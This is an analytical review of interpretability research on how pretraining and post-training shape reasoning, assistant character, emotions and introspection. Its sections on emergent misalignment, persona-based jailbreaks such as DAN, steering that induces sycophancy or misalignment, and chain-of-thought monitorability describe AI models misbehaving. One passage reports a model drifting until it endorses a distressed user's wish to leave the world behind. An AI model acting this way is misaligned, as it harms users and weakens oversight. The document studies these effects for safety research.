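The steering could carry enough information to supply the answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors applied to a small share of tokens cannot. If a solution has 500 tokens, the hybrid steers 50 of them, and there are 15 categories, the choice of which tokens to steer could carry about 230 bits, and the choice of category for each could carry about 195 more. A three-digit answer needs only about 10 bits.

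The vectors stand for general kinds of step, so the hybrid is unlikely to be using them to spell out answers. A smaller effect is more plausible, because the models often disagree where the base model is about to make a mistake, and applying a vector there may be enough to prevent it.

Four control experiments on the 1.5B and 32B RL pairs address part of this concern. On GSM8K and MATH500, the full hybrids recovered about 77% of the gap.

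- **Random directions.** With the learned vectors replaced by random ones of the same length, recovery fell to −28% in the small pair and −13% in the large one. Disturbing the base model at the right moment is therefore not enough.
- **Random categories.** With the learned vectors applied in randomly chosen categories, recovery was 20% to 28%. The choice of category accounts for most of the gain, but not all of it.
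- **Random positions.** When the hybrid steered at random tokens, recovery fell to −8% in the small pair and 28% in the large one.
- **Strength alone.** With both directions and categories randomised, recovery was −8% and −1%.

The hybrids for the 32B distilled pair and QwQ used reasoning models at least as accurate as the ORZ model and steered about twice as many tokens, yet recovered much less. This suggests that guidance from a strong model isn't enough to explain the ORZ hybrid's result.

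This does not fully rule out that the advice matters, because the advice can only help if the steering vectors work, and the vectors for the distilled and mixed pairs fitted their training data less well. A better test would train a classifier to choose the timing and category from the base model's own activations. If the hybrid still recovered most of the gap, the base model would also contain information about when to use each step. If the hybrid failed, the timing would depend on something that only the reasoning model computes.

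The poor fit also weakens the claim that distillation installs new mechanisms. A distilled model copies R1's wording as well as its reasoning, and the vectors have to reproduce both. A model trained only with RL probably writes more like the base model, as the smaller number of steered tokens suggests. If so, its differences from the base model would be easier to reproduce, whether or not they involve new mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery could be due to how they trained the vectors.

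The 32B base model solved 69% of GSM8K problems, fewer than the 7B (72%) and 14B (77%) base models. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be worse at school mathematics, so something other than ability probably lowered its score, such as answering in the wrong format or failing to stop. Some of the gap that the hybrid closed may therefore have little to do with reasoning.

Both studies also examined the same Llama base model and distilled model. Ward and colleagues found their backtracking direction in this pair, but the hybrid recovered nothing for it. Both results make sense if distillation reused the base model's signals but changed how the later layers respond to them. Steering the base model would then fail because it lacks that response. The distilled model's mechanism would combine an old signal with a new response to it.

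### Do new attention heads appear?

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked directly for new components by comparing the circuits they found in models before and after reasoning training. They called an attention head *emergent* if it belonged to the circuit found after training but not the one found before.

During SFT of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on reasoning examples, many heads emerged, about half of them within the first 100 steps. Most remained until the end of training. In the same model, RL produced far fewer emergent heads, and they came and went as the reward rose and fell. The RL method, GRPO, works much like the one used for Olmo 3.

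This fits Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion that distillation adds more than RL does. But every "emergent" head already exists in the base model, which may already use it for something else. To find a circuit, Park and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components matters and kept the highest-ranked ones. A small change can move a head across the cut-off and so into or out of the circuit, which could explain some of the shifting under RL.

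The comparison texts are also a problem. The paper ranks the connections in a reasoning model by contrasting typical openings of its responses, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with typical openings from the base model. Heads that respond to this chatty style could therefore score highly even if they don't contribute to the mathematics.

To test whether the heads matter, Park and colleagues set the output of 5 to 10 of them to zero in two distilled models. For comparison, they removed heads found only in the base model's circuit and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA's factual questions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a science test.

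| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Base-only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Base-only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
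| 7B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6, which the researchers cite as evidence that emergent heads matter, amounts to one problem. The drop on AIME 2025 is three problems. With 30 problems, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

Removing the base-only heads lowered the smaller model's GPQA and AMC scores more than removing the emergent heads did. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads raised three of the four scores, with four more problems solved on AIME 2024. Park and colleagues suggest that some of the emergent heads interfere with the model's reasoning, but chance could also explain much of the improvement. These results don't show that the emergent heads are responsible for the models' reasoning.

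The effect was much larger in the paper's own SFT model, where removing about ten emergent heads often brought scores close to zero. This shows that the heads are important for something, but not necessarily for reasoning, since removing TriviaQA heads from the small distilled model also reduced every score to zero. This SFT run also made the model worse overall, because the model began to overcomplicate problems it had previously solved. The emergent heads may have had more to do with the new style than with better reasoning.

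The researchers also changed the strength of heads that had emerged after 100 steps of RL, this time in the base model. Raising the heads' output by 30% increased the score on a mathematics benchmark from 56 to 60, while halving it instead increased the score to 63. Because both changes raised the score, it is hard to say what the heads contribute.

The difference between SFT and RL over the course of training is therefore better evidence than the ablations. A small Llama 3.2 model was an exception to this pattern. When Park and colleagues trained it with RL, many more heads emerged after step 500, spread across the early and middle layers. They suspect that the model was worse at mathematics to begin with, so RL had to improve a broader range of skills.

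That matters for the 76% recovery figure, because all four of Venhoff and colleagues' RL pairs start from Qwen2.5 models. RL may mostly reuse old steps when the base model is already good at the subject, and change more when it isn't. Many reasoning models also don't go straight from pretraining to RL. Olmo 3 Think and QwQ both trained on other models' reasoning before RL, and QwQ's results resemble those of the distilled models.

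Park and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B's performance with and without thinking before it answers. The model solved 80% of AIME 2024 problems with thinking and 30% without, but they found no attention heads used only in thinking mode. The written steps probably account for much of the improvement, since they give the model more computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results. Both modes belong to the same finished model, so this comparison cannot show when the heads they share formed.

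### How a whole solution unfolds

A model could also keep its old components but move between them differently as it works through a problem. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* by treating a written solution as a sequence of internal states.

They took the activation at the end of each sentence and compressed it to a short vector z. They then fitted a model in which the network is always in one of a few states, and each state s has its own rule for how z changes from one sentence to the next:

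$$z_{t+1} = A_s z_t + b_s + \text{noise}$$

The fitted model also includes a probability of moving from each state to every other state. Shuffling the sentences removed the fitted model's advantage over a simpler model with a single rule, so the states depend on the order of the reasoning.

The table shows how these measures differ between each base model and its reasoning version. The last column measures how far the transition probabilities are from those of completely random switching between states.

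| Base model and reasoning version | Effective number of states | Probability of staying in the same state | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, R1-Distill | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, R1-Distill | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, R1-Distill | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, QwQ | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

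The states became clearly more persistent only in Llama, and slightly more so in the 32B pair, despite the paper's title. Harrasse and colleagues put more weight on the values in the last column, which rise in every pair. They interpret this increase as a sign that reasoning models have a more differentiated pattern of transitions.

But the last column can be calculated almost exactly from the other two. If a model stays in its current state with probability p and otherwise moves to any of the other K − 1 states with equal probability, its distance from random switching is p − 1/K. For the 1.5B reasoning model, this gives 0.79 − 1/5.30, or 0.60, and the reported value is 0.61. The formula reproduces all eight values to within 0.02, so the averages are no evidence that the models prefer particular sequences of states. The changes are in the other two columns, where two of the Qwen models used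 about twice as many states and Llama stayed in its states for longer.

The extra states may not be new to the network. The activations came from solutions the models wrote, and a reasoning model may write kinds of steps a base model rarely writes. Running both models over the same text, as Ward and colleagues did, would help show whether the base model can enter those states too.

Harrasse and colleagues also nudged the base models' activations towards the reasoning models' pattern of transitions, which let the base models solve some problems they had consistently failed. Like the hybrid results, this suggests that a base model can do more reasoning than it normally does. The researchers suggest that RL stabilises states the base model already has, but none of their four pairs tests RL on its own.

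### Can RL exceed the base model's abilities?

A separate dispute concerns what models can solve, whatever happens inside them. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

In *Does reinforcement learning really incentivize reasoning capacity in LLMs beyond the base model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RL do better than their base models when given few attempts, but that the base models can match or overtake them when given many. Harrasse and colleagues place this result in a growing body of work showing that RL makes a model find good solutions more reliably but narrows the range of solutions it tries. Li and colleagues' results for Tülu 3.1 fit this pattern.

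RL can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model can solve only the first.

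This is evidence that the base model can already produce many of the solutions that RL makes common, but it is weaker evidence about mechanisms. With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning or a lucky guess, especially if the answer is a small whole number. A base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts may also use a different method from one that succeeds most of the time.

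The pattern is also not a limit on all RL. RL can reinforce one rare success, then build on what the model learned from it, so a long run could reach solutions that the base model would practically never produce. Whether it does depends on the length of training, the problems and the base model. The Llama 3.2 results are a reason not to generalise from models that were already good at mathematics.

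### Reasoning without written steps

When a model writes out its solution, it is hard to separate what the network can compute from how well it organises the written steps. Asking for an answer with no written reasoning removes most of the effect of that organisation.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without written steps improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average pretraining loss, so it is lower for models that predict text better. Some architecture changes also improved unwritten reasoning. RL and training on model-generated data could instead make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence linking a base model's perplexity to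 what its fine-tuned versions can do without writing out their reasoning.

This is consistent with the idea that pretraining builds most of the individual computations and RL teaches a model to combine them over a long written solution. But perplexity is a single number for the whole network, so it can't show which circuits improved. Developers also tend to improve several parts of training at once, so a correlation across models doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

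Perplexity also leaves much of the overall progress unexplained. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) compared open reasoning models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models whose base models had equal perplexity, scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Better post-training probably accounts for part of this improvement, which could come from new circuits or from using old circuits at better moments.

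## Does the assistant's character come from pretraining or post-training?

Post-training gives a model a character as well as skills. A base model can continue a text in the voice of a pirate, a doctor or an angry forum user, depending on what came before, whereas a chat model answers almost everything as a helpful AI assistant. Researchers call a consistent character like this a persona. Post-training could build the assistant persona from scratch, or it could make the default some mixture of characters that the base model can already write.

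### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where the assistant sits among other personas. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts. Another language model judged how fully each response took on the role, and they discarded the responses that failed to do so. They then averaged the middle-layer activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

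Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, account for 70% of the variation among the role vectors. The strongest direction runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The roles fall in nearly the same order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. When a model answered as itself, its average activation lay almost at the consultant end of this direction, but well away from the ends of the next nine directions.

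The researchers therefore defined an Assistant Axis v for each model:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r$$

The first term is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and the second is the average over all R roles that the model fully played.

Steering along the axis changes which character the model writes as. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With steering away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign them a villainous role. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time.

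Lu and colleagues also tried intervening only when an activation fell below a minimum value along the axis, raising it to that minimum. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four capability benchmarks. Finished models evidently use the axis, or something close to it, to stay in character.

### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues tested in two ways whether the axis predates post-training. In the first, the base version of Gemma 2 27B read role-play responses written by the instruct version. The main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two models, so base Gemma already distinguishes these personas in much the same way, at least when it reads them. Some similarity is expected, because a bard and a reviewer differ in wording and tone, and a good text predictor has to track both. The result also doesn't show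 that the base model treats the assistant end of the axis as special.

In the second test, the researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B by adding the axis from the instruct versions to their activations. The steered models then continued the phrases "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The researchers collected 400 completions for each phrase at each steering strength and used a language model to sort them.

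Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions about supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and fewer about a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly inherits its meaning from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. The completions support the first conclusion, because the later layers of the base models already connect the axis with helpful professionals without any assistant training.

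These steering results don't show that a base model uses the axis when nobody steers it. As with the false baking fact in the Delta-Crosscoder study, steering shows only how the later layers respond. A base model might rarely produce this combination of helpfulness, calm and professionalism by itself. It also has no default character for the axis to measure distance from. A more direct test would be to have the base model write its own dialogue for consultants and ghosts, then check whether its activations separate along the instruct model's axis.

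### Emotions before and after post-training

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares another part of character, emotion, across pretraining and post-training. The Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who feel that emotion. They computed each emotion's vector by averaging the activations over its stories and subtracting the average over all emotions. They also removed directions that vary strongly in emotionally neutral text.

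These vectors affect what the model does. Steering with "blissful" while Claude read about certain activities made it choose those activities more often, and steering with "hostile" made it choose them less often. Steering with "loving" made Claude more sycophantic. When a user believed their paintings predicted the future, the steered model called the paintings a "profound gift". The researchers stress that none of this implies that Claude feels anything.

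To see what post-training had changed, researchers gave the pretrained and finished models the same prompts, some neutral and some emotionally difficult. They measured how closely each model's activation matched each emotion vector at the colon after "Assistant", just before the response. The two models' measurements correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. The pretrained model's measurements therefore account for about 69% of the variation in the finished model's measurements on neutral prompts and 45% on difficult ones.

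Post-training changed the vectors' activity in similar ways on neutral and difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of shifts. Vectors such as "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy" became more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" became less so. Sample replies changed in the same direction. When told it was basically perfect, the pretrained model wrote that it was flattered, while the post-trained model wrote that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

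Sofroniew and colleagues take the 0.90 correlation to mean that post-training shifts emotional tone in the same way across situations. But the correlation would also be close to 1 if post-training simply added one fixed vector c to the activation at that colon, whatever the prompt, because the match with each emotion vector e would then shift by roughly c · e every time. The fixed vector might represent a more subdued tone, or something else about being the assistant that happens to overlap with the emotion vectors. The 171 emotions also aren't independent measurements, since vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions.

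The researchers acknowledge that all of these comparisons assume each vector means the same thing in both models. They took the vectors from the finished model and did not check whether post-training had rotated them. They find the assumption plausible because the results look coherent and Anthropic had earlier reported stable representations in the same model. But a drop in the match with "cheerful" could mean that the pretrained model represents cheerfulness along a slightly different direction. Computing the vectors separately in each model and swapping them, as Du and colleagues did for truthfulness, would test the assumption.

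The study also found that the two models mostly preferred the same activities, but the finished model consistently ranked misaligned and unsafe tasks lower. Post-training seems to have left most of the model's preferences unchanged and altered the ones its developers cared about most.

### When narrow training changes the whole character

Another way to study where character comes from is to look at fine-tuning that goes wrong. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight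 selected questions, but in 6% on a list of 48.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The misalignment may therefore have come from the kind of author the original examples implied.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for features representing this author in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's pretraining data, then compared how strongly each feature activated before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment.

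The strongest feature, called the toxic persona feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Several other features respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. The increase in the feature's activation distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison.

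Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many personas, some of them malicious. Training on bad advice can lower the model's loss by making such a persona more active, since a malicious character is more likely to give bad advice. The same persona also says other malicious things, so the change spreads to topics the bad advice didn't cover.

Several of their results fit this account. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information about a character than a written example does. Some of the resulting reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" or DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak, in their written reasoning. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing safety training. The persona feature's activation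 also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

The misalignment is easy to reverse. After training on 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. Training it instead on 120 examples of good health advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5%.

### One persona or many?

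If bad fine-tuning draws on something already in the model, different kinds of bad data should lead to similar internal changes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found that the directions for misalignment converged across fine-tuning topics. This convergence makes it more likely that the starting model makes such a change easy, but it does not prove that the direction existed before fine-tuning, because several runs from the same starting weights could also learn the same new direction.

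Nadaf tested this more directly by extracting a persona signal from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including code and sports, and kept the four strongest directions in each. These sets overlapped at 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical and random sets would score about 0.0008.

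Adding this signal to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time, more than in the fine-tuned model it was compared with. Removing the signal from the activations throughout a bad fine-tuning run lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. (Later work uses similar interventions to prevent unwanted traits.)

The zero result is weaker evidence than it looks because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Removing the signal may have blocked that learning, not just its generalisation. The security-course control also failed in this model. After 375 steps, training on insecure code gave misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, while the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%. If the model inferred the author's intentions from the data, the educational version should have given the lower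 rates. The evidence here supports the shared persona signal well, but not the idea that the model makes this inference.

Vetter and colleagues found a less unified picture. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, which raised misalignment to between 17% and 35%. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and being an assistant became less active. Of about 30 promising features in each model, roughly a fifth caused misalignment when used for steering. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B raised misalignment to 62%, well above any rate produced by fine-tuning.

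The best features produced different kinds of misaligned character. In Gemma 2 9B, one led to fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, another to rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and a third to calls for mass mobilisation. The features that caused the most misalignment weren't always the ones that could remove it. Emergent misalignment may therefore draw on a family of related characters, and different models may end up with different ones.

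### Did these personas form in pretraining?

The original GPT-4o, Nadaf's Qwen model and the four models in Vetter and colleagues' study had all been through post-training before anyone fine-tuned them on bad advice. The experiments show that misaligned personas existed before that fine-tuning. They can't show whether the personas came from web text or from earlier post-training, which may have taught the models about such characters so that the models would avoid them. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the personas came from pretraining, and Nadaf leaves the question open.

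Vetter and colleagues looked for the source of their harmful features by running them over a million documents from an open pretraining corpus. The corpora used to train the models themselves are not public. The documents that activated the features most were often stories about villains, domination and cruelty. This does not show that the features formed in pretraining, because a feature for villains will activate on villain stories whether the model learned it in pretraining or post-training.

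They then fine-tuned models on the retrieved documents. Training on the stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on the same content did after a language model had turned it into pairs of instructions and responses.

This result helps with the question of where the assistant's character comes from, because it separates knowing a character from speaking as that character by default. A story about a tyrant gives a model more practice at writing tyrants, while a tyrannical answer to a user's question trains it to write the assistant as a tyrant. However, the rewritten data differed in both phrasing and format, and either could be responsible. Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

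*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival reading, in which fine-tuning damages the model's system of personas instead of making a different persona the default. It proposes a test to distinguish the two readings. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while also training it to answer personality questionnaires under various assigned personas as the base model does. If the assistant still became harmful while the other personas stayed distinct and stable, a change of default persona would be enough to explain the misalignment.

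### What post-training adds

Some parts of the assistant's character have no obvious counterpart among human personas, such as being a language model, having a developer and facing deprecation. Lu and colleagues made base models more helpful by steering them along the axis, but they think the axis became associated with being an AI during post-training. Minder and colleagues found a feature for questions about the model's feelings in the chat version of Gemma but not in the base version, which also suggests that post-training adds some of these parts.

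In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' sample replies, however, the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 already describes itself as "an AI assistant created by Anthropic". The question had mentioned Anthropic, and the text was laid out as a conversation with an assistant, whereas the prompt "My job is to" gives no hint that the speaker is a machine. Newer web text also contains chatbot transcripts that could teach a base model about AI assistants, and developers can add documents about how an AI should behave. The association with "being an AI" may therefore form during post-training in the Gemma and Llama models that Lu and colleagues studied, but during pretraining in newer models.

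Post-training also has to keep the character stable across situations, and it does so unevenly. In long conversations simulated by Lu and colleagues, their three instruct models stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own awareness. The latest user message predicted much of a model's position on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). In one conversation, Llama drifted until it endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Ordinary requests for explanations could bring the assistant persona back, so it was still present in these models even when the conversation no longer triggered it.

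Deliberate attempts to shape character seem to have a similar limit. Jack Lindsey, who worked on both the Assistant Axis and the emotion study, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is one company's experience rather than an experimental result, but it comes from people who can see both the training and its results.

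It also seems hard to reconcile with emergent misalignment, where training on a few thousand examples on one topic changes behaviour almost everywhere. One possible explanation is that training generalises widely when it pushes a model towards a character that appears throughout its pretraining text, such as a cartoon villain. A company's intended assistant, with particular views on flattery and its own replacement, has fewer precedents in that text, so post-training may have to teach it one situation at a time. If so, traits that often occur together in fictional and real people should generalise from fewer examples than traits that rarely do.

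## Can post-training build a circuit that the base model lacks?

The evidence for new structure has so far been weak. Chat-only features may be old features with new triggers, and the attention heads that emerge in reasoning training already exist in the base model. A better candidate is a circuit that lets some post-trained models detect when a researcher has altered their activations. Base models fail when tested for this ability, and researchers have traced the circuit in some detail.

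### Injecting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the test. A researcher tells the model they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. On those trials, they add a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations. They then ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. The models reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so they could not have inferred it from their own output.

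Post-training affected the results. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and variants trained from the same base model to avoid refusals did better.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. For each of 500 concepts, they took the activation at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They usually added four times this vector at layer 37 of 62, and a language model judged the answers.

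The detection rate is the share of trials with an injection on which the model claims to detect something, and the false positive rate is the same share for trials without one. A model that always answers yes scores 100% on both, so only the difference between them shows whether the model can tell the trials apart. The instruct version of Gemma detected 38% of injections with no false positives. Its detection rate for individual concepts ranged from 100% for garlic to zero for silk.

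### Which stage of training matters

The base version of Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without one. Making this model less likely to answer yes overall would lower both rates together, so something after pretraining must have connected the answer to the injection.

The missing chat format is unlikely to fully explain the difference between the base and instruct models. The base model was given the conversation as plain text with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, but the instruct model still detected some injections, without false positives, when it was given plain text with no roles.

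Gemma's developers did not release checkpoints from between the training stages, so Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B instead. Its base and SFT checkpoints both had many false positives and could not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The DPO checkpoint was the first to have almost no false positives and still detect some injections.

To find out which part of DPO was responsible, they trained small add-on weights on 5,000 preference pairs under different conditions. All but one run started from the SFT checkpoint. The last column gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

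| Training | What the model learns from | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Preferred relative to rejected responses | +14.4 |
| Margin loss | The same contrast, with a different formula | +14.3 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | The same contrast, with no reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO on the base model | The same contrast, without SFT first | +8.4 |
| DPO with shuffled labels | Pairs with "preferred" assigned at random | +0.6 |
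| None | The SFT checkpoint as released | −11.5 |
| SFT on preferred responses | Good responses only | −13.5 |
| SFT with a penalty for drifting | Good responses only, staying close to the original model | −15.6 |
| SFT on rejected responses | Bad responses only | −16.2 |
| Reversed DPO | Rejected relative to preferred responses | −21.8 |

Training on the preferred responses alone did not help, although DPO used the same texts. The model had to learn from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, and the labels could not be swapped.

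The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Leaving out any one domain, such as safety, code or mathematics, still gave a difference of 8 to 14 points. Pairs from a single domain gave a difference of 4 to 15 points, and the multilingual pairs alone did as well as the full set. The ability therefore looks like a side effect of training, similar to the cue-following that 200 ordinary assistant examples were enough to trigger in Llama.

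Macar and colleagues did not find out why contrast has this effect. One possibility is that DPO, unlike SFT, directly lowers the probability of bad responses, which also makes unfounded claims less likely. This could explain why false positives disappear, but not why the model still says yes after an injection.

The result also depends on the training settings. With a β of 0.5 instead of 0.1, DPO gave OLMo a difference of about zero. In the Gemma base model, the best DPO run reached only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the official instruct model. Google's full training recipe evidently includes something these runs lacked.

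The evidence that DPO produces the ability comes mostly from OLMo, while the evidence for the circuit comes from Gemma, where DPO alone had little effect. The experiments therefore don't show that DPO builds this circuit in either model.

### How the circuit works

To find the circuit, Macar and colleagues used transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features at a time. They describe a circuit with these steps:

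1. The researcher injects a concept at layer 37.
2. In the next few layers, *evidence carriers* become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular concepts, such as a geology feature for granite, and others to many.
3. The evidence carriers suppress *gate features* in layers 45 to 61. Without an injection, the gates are active and promote the answer "No".
4. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "Yes".

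A typical gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activity falls when the researchers either add or subtract the concept vector, so a plot of activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

The MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect of any single component. When the researchers replaced its output with its average output from trials without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.0% to 24.2%. More than half of the detections remained, so this MLP is important but far from the whole mechanism.

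The gates had a larger effect as a group. An injection lowers their activation, so the researchers reset up to 200 of them to their values without an injection, which cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead set the gates to their injected values on trials with no injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. Features that directly promote "Yes" had no measurable effect.

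The evidence carriers are much more diffuse. The researchers had to reset about 441,000 of them to reduce detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Calling them parts of a circuit uses the term loosely, since no small group of them is necessary or sufficient. But resetting the carriers connected to the main gate roughly doubled its activity during an injection, which supports the link between steps 2 and 3.

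Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, object that transcoders only approximate the original network and that a language model used as a judge may misgrade free-form answers. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions and asked the model for the position or "none", so they could score the answers without a judge. Three instruct models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

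They also found a gate, but it was made up of 32 attention heads in the middle layers. One or two *router heads* in a later layer helped select the position. When the gate heads' output came from an injection at one position and the router heads' output came from an injection at another, the answer matched the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

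Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can name a position only if attention carries information from that position to the end of the prompt. The second study makes it more likely that detection involves some kind of gate, but all of its models had been post-trained, so we can't tell from it when the gate formed.

### Is the circuit really absent from the base model?

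In the base model, the upside-down V was present but much weaker for the two layer-45 gates that Macar and colleagues examined in detail. They describe it as absent for a third gate, in layer 50. These measurements support a weaker claim than their description of the circuit as absent from base models.

They also found that no single component affected detection in the base model. But the base model claimed detection equally often with and without an injection, so the test had no injection effect to remove. The result would have been the same if the base model had contained most of the circuit without using it.

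The choice of dictionary is also a problem. The researchers applied transcoders trained on the instruct model to every version. This puts all the measurements on the same scale, but it could miss features that have a different direction in the base model, as could Sawmya and colleagues' SAE. Using a transcoder trained on the base model, or a crosscoder trained on both, would be a fairer test.

Many of the parts look like things a text predictor would learn anyway. The main gate is active just before "no" in phrases such as "can't say no" and in answers to frequently asked questions. The evidence carriers include features for astronomy, geology and exclamations. As with the villain features, these examples don't prove that the features formed in pretraining, but a model probably doesn't need preference training to represent geology or predict the word "no".

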